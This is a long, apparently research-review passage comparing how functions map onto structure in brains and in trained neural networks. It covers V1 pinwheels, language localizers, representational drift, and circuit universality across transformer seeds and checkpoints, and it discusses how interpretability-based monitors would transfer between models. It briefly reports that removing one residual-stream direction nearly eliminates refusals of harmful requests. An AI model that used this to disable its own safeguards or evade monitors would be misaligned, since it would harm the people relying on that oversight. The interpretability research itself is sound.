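| Cat | 13 | 3.24 | 3.06–3.42 |
| Tree shrew | 26 | 3.08 | 2.99–3.16 |
| Galago (a small primate) | 9 | 3.12 | 2.93–3.27 |
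| Ferret raised in the dark | 21 | 3.30 | 3.16–3.42 |

The densities of the four species were statistically indistinguishable from one another and from π (about 3.14). Ferrets raised in the dark had a density slightly above π, so seeing may refine the layout, but a density close to π develops without it.

Different theories predict different pinwheel densities, so the measured value helps to tell them apart. A model in which neurons influence one another over long distances across the cortex predicts π. Schottdorf and colleagues tested a rival theory, in which random connections from the retina determine each neuron's preference. With a perfectly regular retina, this theory predicts a density of about 3.46, which is above the confidence interval for every species, and adding realistic irregularities did not remove the mismatch. Weigand and Cuntz (2018), in *Optimal wiring imposes fixed cortical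 hypercolumn sizes*, explain the constant differently. They estimate that each pinwheel contains about 30,000 neurons in every species, so the number of pinwheels per square millimetre varies with how densely the neurons are packed.

The species share a statistic, the density of pinwheels. Keil and Wolf note that the local arrangement of preferences never exactly repeats. The density therefore predicts how many pinwheels a piece of V1 will contain, but not where they will be or which orientation a given point will prefer.

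The circuits behind the maps also differ. In cats, connections from the thalamus tune neurons in layer IV to orientation. In tree shrews, layer IV neurons lack this tuning, and circuits within the cortex compute orientation. The two species therefore match in function and in the statistics of their layout, but not in the relations between parts.

Keil and Wolf argue that this similarity probably evolved independently, because the last common ancestor of ferrets and tree shrews had a very small brain. The tenrec, a living mammal with a similarly small neocortex, has only 2 mm² of visual cortex. One complete set of orientations (an area of Λ²) takes up 0.4 to 1.4 mm² in species with maps, so the ancestor would have had little room for a map. If the two lineages did evolve the same layout independently, the likely reason is that similar rules of self-organization lead to similar results.

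Evidence from the wallaby complicates both this argument and the constant. Jung, Almasi and colleagues (2022), in *Orientation pinwheels in primary visual cortex of a highly visual marsupial*, found pinwheels in the V1 of the wallaby, whose lineage separated from that of cats and primates about 160 million years ago. They suggest that early mammals already had the genes for pinwheels, and that rodents and rabbits later lost the maps. If so, the shared layout would be partly inherited, and weaker evidence that separate systems converge.

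Jung and colleagues measured an average pinwheel density of 2.62 in six wallabies, with individual values from 1.95 to 2.97. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 2.2 to 3.05, which narrowly excludes π. But four of the six maps came from the part of V1 that serves the edge of the visual field, where preferences often formed long bands instead of pinwheels. The two maps from the part that serves central vision averaged 2.81, and two animals are too few to tell whether the density there differs from π. So the wallaby data are good evidence that pinwheels are widespread among mammals and moderate evidence against a universal density.

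Some animals see well without any such map. Squirrels and agoutis (large South American rodents) rely heavily on vision, and their V1 neurons are tuned to orientation, but neurons with different preferences are mixed together in a "salt-and-pepper" arrangement. The size of V1 doesn't explain the difference. The mouse lemur has pinwheels in a V1 of only 48 mm², while the agouti has none in a V1 about as large as a cat's.

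Jung and colleagues found a better predictor, the ratio of output cell density at the retina's densest point to that at its edge. This ratio is at least seven in species with pinwheels and less than four in species without them. Nobody has yet studied a species with a ratio between these values. All the species without pinwheels are also rodents or rabbits, so the difference in ratio may only reflect their shared ancestry.

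### Finding the same region in different people

The human language areas lie mainly in the frontal and temporal lobes, usually on the left. Lipkin, Tuckute and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistic atlas for the language network based on precision fMRI data*, aligned scans of 806 adults to a standard brain. In each person they marked the 10% of voxels whose response to language most exceeded their response to a degraded version of it, such as strings of nonwords. The most consistent location in the left hemisphere was marked in 82% of people, compared with the 10% expected from random marking. The position of the language areas is therefore strongly constrained, but no single coordinate reliably locates them in everyone.

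The size of the language areas also varied. The median person had 1,908 left-hemisphere voxels with a statistically significant preference for language, and the middle half of the sample ranged from 1,197 to 2,594. Part of this variation may come from differences in fMRI signal strength, because a weaker signal leaves fewer voxels above a fixed threshold.

Researchers have often dealt with such variation by averaging everyone's activity at each coordinate, which can produce a region that nobody has. Suppose a coordinate falls in a language area in six people out of ten, and in a neighbouring arithmetic area in the other four. The language area's response is 2 to sentences and 0 to sums, and the arithmetic area's is the reverse. The group average is then 1.2 for sentences and 0.8 for sums, which looks like a single region that responds to both, and slightly more to sentences. Lipkin and colleagues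 found a milder form of this problem in real data: regions defined from the group gave smaller language responses than regions defined in each person.

The alternative is a functional localizer, a short test that finds a region anew in each brain. Tuckute, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *A 3.5-minute-long reading-based fMRI localizer for the language network*, describe the usual procedure for language:

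1. The person lies in the scanner and reads sentences in some blocks and lists of pronounceable nonwords in others, one word at a time.
2. For each voxel, researchers calculate a t-value, which measures how much more strongly it responds to sentences than to nonwords, relative to the noise.
3. They overlay a set of large search regions that show where language areas usually lie, based on scans of 220 other people. The left hemisphere has five, three in the frontal lobe and two in the temporal lobe.
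4. Within each search region, they select the 10% of voxels with the highest t-values in this person.
5. They measure how the selected voxels respond to the material that the study is really about.

Any measurement of the voxels' language preference has to use data that wasn't used to select them. Some voxels reach the top 10% partly because noise raised their measured preference, so the data used for selection will exaggerate it. Lipkin and colleagues selected voxels using all but one of a person's scanner runs, measured the response in the remaining run, and repeated this for every run.

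The localizer is quick enough for routine use. Tuckute and colleagues showed each word for 200 milliseconds instead of 450 and tested both versions on 24 adults. A single 3.5-minute run of the fast version worked better than the standard version, because it raised responses to sentences and lowered responses to nonwords.

In Trott's terms, a localizer is a search for a functional match within loose positional limits. It has weaknesses that would also affect a search for matching heads in two networks. Step 4 always selects 10% of the voxels in a region, even if the person has no language area there, and only separate data can reveal the mistake. The search also misses anything outside the regions drawn in advance. Finally, it shows that a region responds selectively to language, but not that the person uses the region for language.

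*Individual variation in the functional lateralization of human ventral temporal cortex* (Blauch, Plaut and colleagues, 2025) describes how areas selective for words and faces vary between people in location, size, shape and number. The main word area, on the underside of the brain, is usually on the left, but it tends to be on the right in people whose frontal and temporal language areas are stronger on the right. Blauch and colleagues also found that people whose word responses there leaned further to one side tended to show the same lean in several other regions involved in reading. The word area's relation to the language areas seems more consistent than its position, although these correlations can't show which region determines the side of the others.

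### Different circuits, same behaviour

Cats and tree shrews produce orientation tuning with different circuits. This is an example of degeneracy, in which different structures produce the same behaviour. The classic study of degeneracy concerns a much simpler system, a group of neurons that controls stomach movements in lobsters and crabs. These neurons fire in a repeating three-burst pattern called the pyloric rhythm.

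In *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) built a computer model of this circuit with three cells and seven synapses. They tried five or six versions of each cell and five or six strengths of each synapse, which gave 20,250,000 circuits in all. About 450,000 of these, or 2%, produced a rhythm whose timing was within the range recorded from real lobsters. Some of these rhythms were almost indistinguishable even though the circuits had very different cells and synapses.

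Swapping units in a network only relabels the same circuit. The successful circuits in the lobster model differ by more than their labels, because the three cells have distinct roles and no relabelling would turn one circuit into another.

Degeneracy creates a problem for averaging similar to the one with brain coordinates. Suppose a behaviour requires the product of two synaptic strengths to be 12. Strengths of 2 and 6 work, and so do 6 and 2, but their average, 4 and 4, gives 16. Circuits that behave identically can also respond differently to an intervention. Adding 1 to the first strength raises the product to 18 in the first circuit and to 14 in the second.

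The simulation shows that many solutions exist, but animals may not use them all. Development could restrict real lobsters to a small part of the range, much as a training procedure could favour some of the circuits a network might use.

### One brain from week to week

Even within one brain, single neurons can change what they respond to over time while behaviour stays the same, which neuroscientists call representational drift. This complicates comparing a brain with itself at a later date, which ought to be easier than comparing two brains.

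Driscoll, Pettit and colleagues (2017) reported one of the founding experiments in *Dynamic reorganization of neuronal activity patterns in parietal cortex*. They trained five mice to run through a virtual T-shaped maze, where white walls at the start meant the reward was on the left and black walls meant it was on the right. Once the mice were experts, the researchers tracked individual neurons in the posterior parietal cortex, which links sensation to action, for about a month.

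On a typical day, 29.1% of the active neurons distinguished the two kinds of trial better than chance. Only about 2% did so on every day the researchers could identify them. Neurons mostly gained or lost a preference, and just 4.7% switched to the opposite one. The proportion of neurons with a clear peak of activity somewhere in the maze stayed about the same.

The mice still needed this part of the cortex. When the researchers silenced it in a separate group, correct turns fell from about 85% to just above chance, and silencing had a similar effect weeks after the mice had mastered the task. The silencing may also have affected neighbouring tissue, but the result makes it unlikely that the neurons drifted because the task no longer depended on them.

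*Stable task information from an unstable neural population* describes a theory of how behaviour could stay the same despite drift, in which activity changes mainly in ways that do not affect later areas. If a later neuron adds the activity of two others, it receives a total of 4 whether they fire at 3 and 1 or at 1 and 3. With thousands of neurons, many such changes are possible. Driscoll and colleagues found that a fixed readout of the whole population could still identify the kind of trial better than chance on other days. The readout was less accurate than the mice, which performed almost perfectly, so later areas may also have to adjust.

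The cause of drift is less clear. *Sensory experience steers representational drift in mouse visual cortex* contrasts two possibilities. If synapses change at random, responses should drift in no consistent direction, whereas if experience drives the changes, the direction should reflect that experience. In earlier work, smelling an odour every day halved the rate of drift in the olfactory cortex's response to it, but some studies of the hippocampus, which is important for memory, found that experience made responses less stable. *Representational drift without synaptic plasticity* presents a model in which neurons' tuning changes only because they become easier or harder to excite.

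Drift may also have a use. *Memory engram stability and flexibility* lists proposals that it helps the brain keep learning and that it marks when events happened, along with a proposal that it is a defect the brain has to work around. The idea about timing draws on *Hippocampal ensemble dynamics timestamp events in long-term memory*, a study in which only about 7% of the recorded cells were active on every day of the experiment. Cells that signalled a place on more than one day usually signalled the same place, so the set of active cells changed more than the places that individual cells signalled.

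Some neurons drift less than others. *Stability and flexibility of odor representations in the mouse olfactory bulb* reports fairly stable responses to odours over months. Stability can also depend on the stimulus. According to *Stimulus-dependent representational drift in primary visual cortex*, a V1 neuron can keep its basic tuning while its responses to natural scenes change.

Natural scenes also give an animal more to look at, so responses to them may appear to drift because the animal's gaze changes. Yuan, Serences and Aoi (2026), in *Changes in perceptual sampling contribute to representational drift*, tracked the eyes of 14 adults who viewed photographs in six sessions over two to four weeks. The further apart two sessions were, the more a person's gaze differed on the same picture. The researchers then darkened the parts of each picture that the person had looked at less, and fed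 the results to an image network. The network's activity appeared to drift in all four layers they examined, even though its weights were fixed.

This shows that shifts in gaze can produce apparent drift, but not that they explain the drift seen in mice. In *Coordinated Representational Drift Across the Mouse Cortex*, Peters, Hope and colleagues (2026) tested a broader version of the objection. They recorded more than 110,000 neurons in four regions of the cortex while six mice ran through a figure-of-eight maze in up to 14 sessions over 47 days. The similarity between the population's activity in two sessions followed

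similarity = 0.505 × e^(−d/9.51),

where d is the number of sessions between them. At this rate, similarity halves about every 6.6 sessions, or roughly every 23 days.

The drift slowed only slightly when Peters and colleagues removed the effects of changes in the mice's position, speed, acceleration and the force they applied to the apparatus. The four regions also drifted at similar rates, and when one changed more than expected between sessions, the others tended to do so too. The researchers take this as a sign that the cortex coordinates its drift. But they did not measure gaze or arousal. *Contribution of behavioural variability to representational drift* reports that changes in an animal's state can alter activity across many regions at once, including regions that do not respond reliably to the pictures it was shown. An unmeasured change of this kind could also make drift look coordinated,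 so the study by Peters and colleagues weakens the behavioural explanation without ruling it out.

Their other main result was that the drift was consistent with an orthogonal transformation, which rotates or reflects the whole set of activity patterns and leaves the distances between them unchanged. Swapping units in an artificial network is a special case. Two places in the maze that produced similar patterns in the first session would still do so in the last, although different neurons might now be responsible. A decoder that relied on what each neuron signalled in the first session would get steadily worse unless researchers worked out the transformation and corrected for it.

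## How far circuits agree between training runs and during training

Replacing a network with one trained from scratch is a larger change than the gradual drift within a single brain, because the new network's units share no history with the old ones. Developers can keep more of a monitor built for the old network if the two networks' circuits are similar.

In 2020 Chris Olah and colleagues proposed the universality hypothesis, that networks trained on similar tasks learn the same or similar features and circuits. In a passage that Trott quotes, they wrote that if this was true in the strongest sense, researchers could draw up a "periodic table of visual features" and look for its entries in every model. If it was mostly false, they would have to study a few important models "and hope they stop changing every year". They also allowed for cases in between, where some lessons carry over and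 others don't. Six years later, Bali and colleagues still considered it unresolved whether a strong or a weak version holds, because nobody had systematically measured how similar the circuits are.

The cleanest tests compare runs that differ only in seed. When models also differ in size or come from different companies, differences between their circuits are weak evidence about the effect of the seed. Agreement between such models is stronger evidence for universality than agreement between runs that differ only in seed, because it holds across more changes.

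### Heads that form on schedule, but in different layers

Pythia is a family of open language models whose developers saved 154 checkpoints (copies of the weights) during each training run. A later project, PolyPythias, added runs with other seeds. Trott used nine seeds at each of four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, to study previous-token heads, which he calls 1-back heads. He scored each head h on a sentence of n tokens by

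R_h = [A_h(2, 1) + A_h(3, 2) + … + A_h(n, n − 1)] / (n − 1),

where A_h(i, i − 1) is the share of its attention that the head directs from token i to the token before it. A head that always attends to the previous token scores 1.

In these 36 runs, the highest score in the network typically began to rise around step 1,000, after about 2 billion of the 300 billion training tokens. A single curve fitted to all sizes and seeds accounted for 95% of the variation. In larger models, the heads formed slightly earlier and reached higher scores.

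The position of previous-token heads varied more. In the smallest model, which has six layers, the strongest ones were in layer 3 in some seeds and layer 4 in others. Trott suggests that training may have more than one stable outcome for these heads. Across model sizes, later layers had less previous-token attention on average, but no layer or relative depth reliably contained it.

The agreement in timing is imprecise. The early checkpoints are spaced roughly by doubling (256, 512, then 1,000 steps), so two runs could differ by several hundred steps without the difference showing. Trott also measured only attention patterns, so he showed that heads with this pattern recur, but not that the networks depend on them.

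Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, added an ablation, but only in Pythia's main runs. They studied how models disambiguate words such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". They looked for heads that attend from "lamb" to the word that reveals its meaning. They also measured how well distances between the model's vectors for "lamb" in different sentences predicted people's ratings of how related the meanings were.

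In the main 14-million-parameter run, the researchers set to zero the weights that determine where two heads in layer 3 attend. Averaged over training, the model lost about 21 percentage points more of its original score than when they did the same to two other heads in that layer.

They then examined nine other seeds of the same model. In every seed, attention to the revealing word rose most between steps 1,000 and 2,000. The head with the strongest attention was in layer 3 in roughly half the seeds and in layer 4 in the rest. They did not repeat the ablations on these seeds.

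These two studies are less independent than they look. In the test sentences, the word that reveals the ambiguous word's meaning always comes immediately before it, so a previous-token head would attend to the revealing word too. When Rivière and Trott changed the wording to "friendly sort of lamb", one of the two heads in the main run attended to "of" instead. The split between layers 3 and 4 may therefore reflect a single property of previous-token heads, which both studies observed in the same nine seeds.

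### Comparing all the heads

Searching for one kind of head doesn't show how similar two networks are as a whole. Bali and colleagues compared every head in 26 model designs, with 50 seeds for each design of two to eight layers and five for each version of GPT-2 small. To measure the stability of a head in one run, they took these steps:

1. Give 100 prompts to that network and to a second run, and compare the head's attention patterns with those of every head in the same layer of the second run. Identical patterns have a similarity of 1.
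2. Keep the highest average similarity.
3. Repeat this for all the other runs and take the mean.

Any head in the layer can be the match, so the order of the heads doesn't matter. In one eight-layer design, average stability was 1.0 in the first layer and about 0.70 in the fifth. In the eight- and twelve-layer models, the least stable layer was usually near the middle. When the researchers allowed matches in any layer, most heads still matched best with a head at the same depth, but heads from the middle layers often matched one in a neighbouring layer. The split between layers 3 and 4 in Pythia's smallest model fits this pattern.

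Even unrelated heads will have some similarity, because attention weights are never negative and the first token can attend only to itself. Taking the best of eight or more candidates raises the measured similarity further, so a stability of 0.70 does not mean that the heads are 70% the same. Stability also fell sharply when the prompts were longer. The differences between layers are therefore more informative than the values themselves.

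Bali and colleagues also trained matching sets of models with AdamW, a version of the Adam optimizer that shrinks the weights towards zero during training. This made heads in the deeper models noticeably more stable and barely changed how well the models predicted text. Developers may therefore be able to make circuits more repeatable without much loss in performance, though the largest model in the study had only 124 million parameters.

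The residual stream was also more similar between runs than the heads that write to it, which could explain how networks with different heads behave alike. But the researchers had to measure the stream differently, by comparing the arrangement of activity patterns and ignoring rotations, so the two sets of values aren't on the same scale. They also report that in later layers the less stable heads tended to matter more to the model's performance. That would be a problem for monitoring, but the correlations were small and noisy.

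### Universal neurons

Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, compared neurons in five GPT-2 small models that a Stanford group had trained with different seeds. For each neuron in one model, they found the neuron in another model whose activity correlated with it most strongly over 5 million tokens. With thousands of candidates, some will correlate well by luck, so they subtracted a baseline:

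excess = best correlation with a real neuron − best correlation with a random mixture of neurons.

If a neuron's best match is 0.75 and the figure for the best mixture is 0.20, its excess is 0.55. Nandan and colleagues called a neuron universal if its excess was above 0.5, and also tried a lower and a higher threshold.

| Training step | Universal if excess above 0.4 | Above 0.5 | Above 0.6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
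| 100,000 | 9.58% | 4.74% | 2.00% |
| 200,000 | 10.99% | 5.56% | 2.35% |
| 300,000 | 11.33% | 5.71% | 2.41% |

A neuron counts as "universal" if it has one close match in one other model, which is a loose standard. The percentages are averages over such comparisons, so the share of neurons with a match in all four other models could be lower. At the middle threshold, about 94% of neurons had no close counterpart. Their functions may still exist in the other network, since several neurons there could together do what one neuron does in the first.

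Nandan and colleagues found that setting the universal neurons to zero changed the model's predictions much more than zeroing what they describe as all the non-universal neurons. Taken literally, this would mean that GPT-2 small works almost as well without 94% of its neurons, which is hard to believe. An equally large random group from the same layers would have been a more useful control. Zeroing the universal neurons in the first layer also did far more damage than zeroing those in any other layer. The first-layer universal neurons therefore seem important, but the evidence for the rest is weaker.

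### A similar layout with different heads

Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) looked for agreement on a larger scale in *Embryology of a Language Model*. They compared four seeds of a small transformer with 3 million parameters, two layers and 16 heads. For each head, they measured how small weight changes that raise the network's overall error affect each prediction. The head presumably supports a prediction if these changes make the correct next token less probable, and suppresses it if they make that token more probable.

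Each token in its context thus gets 16 numbers, one per head. The researchers used UMAP, a standard technique, to plot the tokens in two dimensions while keeping similar ones close together. The tokens formed a long, thin shape, with separate bands for word beginnings, word endings, numbers and repeated sequences. A "fin" on one side contained spaces that follow other spaces. In the seed described in most detail, the bands were still jumbled at step 9,000 of 50,000 but were distinct by step 17,500, by which time the induction circuit had formed. All four seeds produced a similar shape with the same kinds of token in the same parts, even though the heads that did jobs such as continuing repeated sequences differed from seed to seed.

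This similarity is easy to overrate. About 95% of the variation lay along a single axis, which reflects whether the heads on average support or suppress a token, so a long, thin shape is expected. All four networks also learned from the same kind of text, so the layout may reflect the text as much as the circuits. The second-largest direction of variation is more specific, because it picked out the heads of the induction circuit in every seed. The same analysis could therefore find the circuit each time without using the heads' numbers.

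### How many heads are enough

Circuits can also differ in size. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, began with networks small enough to test exhaustively. They trained 30 recurrent networks, each reading a sequence one item at a time and carrying a state forward in six hidden units. All 30 learned to report perfectly whether the number of 1s so far was odd or even.

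To find out which units carried the answer, the researchers gave a network three digits, such as 101 (an even number of 1s), and in a separate run another three, such as 100 (odd). They copied the values of some hidden units from the second run into the first, then gave the network three more digits. If the copied units carry the running answer, the network should continue as if it had read 100. The success rate μ of a set of units is how often this works over all 512 combinations of digits. The circuit size is the number of units in the smallest set whose success rate exceeds a threshold τ.

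With τ at 0.9, two units carried the answer in ten networks, three units in nineteen networks and four units in one network, although all of them had perfect accuracy.

He and colleagues then ran a similar test on the Mary-and-John task, using OpenAI's GPT-2 small and the five Stanford models. The two prompts in each pair differed only in which name was repeated, so one called for Mary and the other for John. They replaced the outputs of a set of heads at the last token with the same heads' outputs on the other prompt, and checked whether the model's preference switched. They tested every combination of the 14 most influential heads in each model, and every pair among all 144 heads. The sizes at 0.95 and 0.98 below are derived from the success rates within the 14 heads.

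| Model | Best μ, one head | Best μ, two heads | Best μ, three heads | Size at τ = 0.90 | Size at 0.95 | Size at 0.98 | Smallest set at 0.90 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seed 21 | 0.423 | 0.963 | 0.997 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 8.4, 10.10 |
| Seed 49 | 0.375 | 0.907 | 0.992 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 8.0, 10.7 |
| Seed 81 | 0.477 | 0.975 | 0.999 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 8.7, 10.5 |
| Seed 343 | 0.314 | 0.905 | 0.990 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 8.6, 10.0 |
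| Seed 777 | 0.290 | 0.956 | 0.997 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 8.7, 9.0 |
| GPT-2 small (OpenAI) | 0.072 | 0.466 | 0.905 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 |

At a threshold of 0.90, all five seeds need two heads, and at 0.98 all five need three. At 0.95, seed 777 needs two heads and seed 49 needs three, because their best pairs succeed 95.6% and 90.7% of the time. A gap of about five percentage points in success rate thus becomes a difference of one head in circuit size. The success rates describe the models better than the circuit sizes at 0.95 do, since the best pair in every seed succeeds between 90% and 98% of the time.

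OpenAI's model needs at least one more head at each of these thresholds, and its best pair of heads succeeds less than half the time. This gap is much larger than any between the seeds, but the Stanford group used its own data and training recipe, so the gap isn't evidence about the effect of seeds.

In the last column, the smallest set for each of the five seeds has one head in layer 8 and another in layer 9 or 10. The head numbers show no such pattern. Head 8.7 appears in two seeds, but if five models each picked one of twelve head numbers at random, at least two would match 62% of the time.

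In OpenAI's model, the three heads are among those that *Interpretability in the Wild* had identified as steering the name-copying heads away from the repeated name. This makes sense because the two prompts differ in which name is repeated, and these heads pass that information on. The circuit size that He and colleagues report is therefore the number of heads needed to carry one piece of information. The earlier study proposed 26 heads for the whole mechanism. The counts also don't show whether the pairs in the five seeds do the same job, since a head in layer 10 might steer the copying heads or copy names itself.

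### What certification adds

Researchers estimate a success rate from a limited number of prompts, so they can easily misjudge whether a rate near the threshold passes. To measure how often this happens, He et al. set the threshold half a percentage point above the true success rate of the best set of heads, which made the claim "this many heads are enough" false. Testing every candidate set on 100 prompts still supported the claim 38% of the time, and testing on 2,000 prompts did so 16% of the time, because with many candidate sets, one is likely to pass by chance.

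Their alternative is a certificate. The researchers run interventions one after another and accept the claim only once the evidence is strong enough. The rule guarantees that a false claim passes at most 5% of the time, however long the test runs and however many sets they searched. No rule that offers this guarantee, and is sure to accept a true claim eventually, can need fewer interventions on average than

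ln(1/α) / D,

where α is the permitted error rate and D measures how well a single intervention distinguishes the best set's success rate from the threshold. For small gaps, D shrinks with the square of the gap.

For seed 81 at a threshold of 0.90, the gap is 0.075 and this minimum is about 69 interventions, but the actual certificate took a median of 391. For seed 343, the gap is only 0.005, a fifteenth as large, and the certificate took a median of 72,728 interventions. Two heads are enough in both models, but establishing this took 186 times as many interventions for seed 343 as for seed 81.

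He and colleagues then audited seven instruction-tuned models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters, from three families. They registered their claims about circuit size in advance, with a prediction of how many interventions each claim would need. They certified 220 of the 223 audited claims, and in 89% of cases the number of interventions was within the predicted range.

Each of the 223 claims concerned a single model, so the result of 220 out of 223 does not show how often circuits recurred. Most of the claims were also likely to be true, because the researchers had chosen the number of heads after a pilot test on the same model. Certification adds confidence that a difference between two models is not just a product of too few prompts. For example, three models in the Qwen2.5 family name the capitals of countries with at least 99.9% accuracy. The 1.5-billion-parameter model needs exactly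 two heads for this, while the smaller and the larger model each need exactly three. The difference is also one head at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.95, so the choice of threshold doesn't explain it.

The audits also found that one function, refusal, recurred across families. In the five models that refuse most harmful requests, removing a single direction from the residual stream lowered the refusal rate on harmful requests from 65–91% to at most 1.4%. The researchers had to find that direction separately in each model.

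### How circuits change while a network trains

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, looked for circuits at successive checkpoints of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They compared models of different sizes, not models trained from different seeds. The four tasks included the Mary-and-John task and completing "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. At each checkpoint, they took the smallest circuit they could find that reached 80% of the model's performance.

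The same types of head formed after similar amounts of text in most of the models. Induction heads appeared soon after 2 billion tokens and name-copying heads between 2 and 8 billion, about when the models learned the tasks that depend on them. Beyond a certain size, larger models did not learn these tasks any faster. Tigges and colleagues suggest that learning speed may be limited by how quickly the necessary heads form.

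After that, the models stayed good at the tasks while the heads responsible kept changing. Some heads performed their function more weakly or stopped performing it, and others took it over. Tigges and colleagues conclude that the overall algorithm for the Mary-and-John task nevertheless stayed the same. Rivière and Trott saw something similar in the main 14-million-parameter run and called it "passing the baton". Ablating one of the two heads in layer 3 did more harm early in training, and ablating the other did more harm later. These changes resemble representational drift in the mouse cortex, but the networks' weights are still changing in response to the training error, so the cause may be quite different.

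Different models use only loosely similar algorithms. Copy-suppression heads lower the score of a word that has already appeared and that the model is about to predict. When the task is to predict a name, these heads hurt GPT-2 small by lowering the score of the correct name, but they help the Pythia models because they mostly lower the score of the wrong one. Someone who used a monitor built for GPT-2 small on a Pythia model would find the same type of head but misinterpret its activity.

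Nandan and colleagues found more stability in single neurons. More than 80% of the neurons universal at one checkpoint were still universal at the next, rising to more than 90% in the last two layers. Neurons in layers 3 to 5 stopped being universal more often. Their first checkpoint was a quarter of the way through training, when many circuits would already have formed.

Circuit size can also change. Tigges and colleagues found that larger models had larger circuits, but that size could fluctuate considerably during training. He and colleagues measured circuit size at a threshold of 0.95 in one of the five Stanford models. It went from two heads to three and back to two over the last 250,000 of 400,000 training steps, while accuracy stayed between 97.3% and 99.2%. This was another threshold effect, because the best pair's success rate had dipped below 0.95 and then recovered. Someone who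 compared two checkpoints by size alone might wrongly conclude that the mechanism had been replaced.

### Circuits after post-training

Developers usually fine-tune a finished model before release, and Shone and Dunlap found that this reuses existing neurons. In *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Kong, Lee and Jo (2026) studied a more drastic case, in which further training converts an ordinary language model into a masked diffusion model. An ordinary model writes from left to right, while a masked diffusion model starts with blanks and fills them in over several steps, using the text on both sides. They studied two 7-billion-parameter models, Qwen2.5 and LLaMA-2, that other researchers had converted this way.

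For each task, Kong and colleagues selected the 1,000 most important connections before and after the conversion, using only problems that both versions solved. The table converts their overlap scores into numbers of shared connections. Depth is the average layer, weighted by importance.

| Task | Shared of 1,000, Qwen2.5 | Shared of 1,000, LLaMA-2 | Depth, Qwen2.5 | Depth, LLaMA-2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
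| Mary and John | 324 | 162 | 17.5 → 20.4 | 18.2 → 19.8 |
| Later year | 450 | 102 | 18.7 → 14.4 | 17.3 → 11.7 |
| Reaching a target number by arithmetic | 16 | 62 | 16.5 → 4.8 | 17.1 → 5.3 |
| Filling a gap in a text | 367 | 35 | 13.7 → 3.8 | 13.1 → 3.9 |

They conclude that the conversion largely preserves pathways for tasks that depend on the preceding text, like the first two, and reorganizes those for tasks that depend on the whole sequence. The depths support this fairly well, since the pathways for the last two tasks moved about ten layers earlier in both models. The shared connections support it less well, since the Qwen2.5 pair kept more of them for filling a gap than for the Mary-and-John task, and the LLaMA-2 pair kept few for any task. Even in the best case, more than half of the most important connections changed.

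Ordinary fine-tuning probably disturbs circuits much less, because it does not change how a model generates text. But the example shows that a circuit may not survive even when training starts from the same weights.

### What a monitor would need to check

Biderman and colleagues point out that researchers who study a phenomenon across seeds implicitly treat differences between the seeds as noise. Those differences matter a great deal for a monitor that reads particular heads. For example, a monitor built for the Mary-and-John task on seed 21 would read heads 8.4 and 10.10, but in seed 49 the only pair that passes the 0.90 threshold is 8.0 and 10.7. The results from seed 21 would still suggest which layers to search and what kind of intervention to try, but researchers would have to search for the heads again.

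| Axis | Runs that differ only in seed | Other models, or later in training | What to check before reusing a monitor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Functional | Previous-token heads recurred in Pythia. Two heads were enough in all five GPT-2 seeds at a threshold of 0.90. About 6% of neurons had a close match in another run. | Induction and name-copying heads recurred across Pythia sizes. Other heads could take over a function during training. | Find the heads again by what they do, then intervene to confirm that the new network depends on them. |
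| Developmental | Previous-token heads began to form at about step 1,000. | Several types of head formed after similar amounts of text across Pythia sizes. | Confirm that the heads have formed, and test them again after any further training. |
| Positional | Heads often formed in the same or a neighbouring layer. Their numbers within the layer were arbitrary. | Conversion to a diffusion model moved some computations about ten layers earlier. | Search the neighbouring layers too, and more widely after major post-training. |
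| Relational | The same analysis picked out the heads of the induction circuit in four seeds of a small model. | The Mary-and-John algorithm persisted, but copy-suppression heads helped in Pythia and did harm in GPT-2 small. | Test whether each head raises or lowers the right answer in the new network. |
| Configurational | The residual stream was more similar than the heads. Four seeds arranged types of token in a similar way. | In one seed of the small model, the bands of token types became distinct only between steps 9,000 and 17,500. | Refit any decoder to the new network, and test it on data not used for fitting. |

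## What cortex does after injury or loss of input

The networks compared so far were all intact. Studying brains in which injury or surgery has removed a region of cortex or cut off its input can also show how firmly a function is tied to its location. Neuroscientists now dispute whether deprived cortex readily takes on new functions, even in adults, as many of them thought for decades. They disagree partly about what counts as a new function.

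### Monkeys that lost a nerve, a finger or an arm

The touch cortex contains a map of the body in which neighbouring fingers have neighbouring patches and the face lies next to the hand. In the early 1980s Michael Merzenich and colleagues cut adult monkeys' median nerve, which carries touch signals from the palm side of the thumb, index finger and middle finger. Two to nine months later, according to *Topographic reorganization of somatosensory cortical areas 3b and 1 in adult monkeys* (1983), all of the nerve's former territory in the map responded to the surrounding skin. The researchers called some of these responses "new" because they had not found them there before the cut and the same skin also kept its usual place in the map. When they amputated a monkey's middle finger, the index and ring fingers seemed to take over its patch.

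A later review, *Adult neuroplasticity employs developmental mechanisms*, treats the evidence from nerve-cutting experiments as conclusive. Cutting a nerve removes input to a precisely known part of the brain's touch map. The species studied also have fairly smooth brains with this map on the outer surface, so researchers could mark each recording site on a photograph and follow the same region over time.

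The borders in such experiments moved by only 1 to 2 mm, about as far as the branches of a single thalamic axon spread. In 1991 Pons and colleagues described changes about ten times as large in monkeys that had lost the sensory input from an arm long before. Neurons in the hand's territory now responded to touch on the lower face. Existing branches seemed too short to explain this, so researchers suspected that new connections had grown within the cortex.

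### How a map can change when the neurons don't

These were winner-takes-all maps. Researchers touched different parts of the skin and labelled each patch of cortex with the part that produced the strongest response. Suppose a patch responds with a strength of 10 to the index finger and 6 to the middle finger, so researchers label it "index". If the monkey loses its index finger, the strongest response they can still measure is the 6, so they now label the patch "middle". The border on the map has moved, although the patch's response to the middle finger has not changed.

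Real changes in a patch of cortex can produce the same new label. In each row below, the patch originally responds to the index finger with a strength of 10.

| What happens after the loss | Response to middle finger before | Response to middle finger after | Change of label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unmasking only | 6 | 6 | Index → middle |
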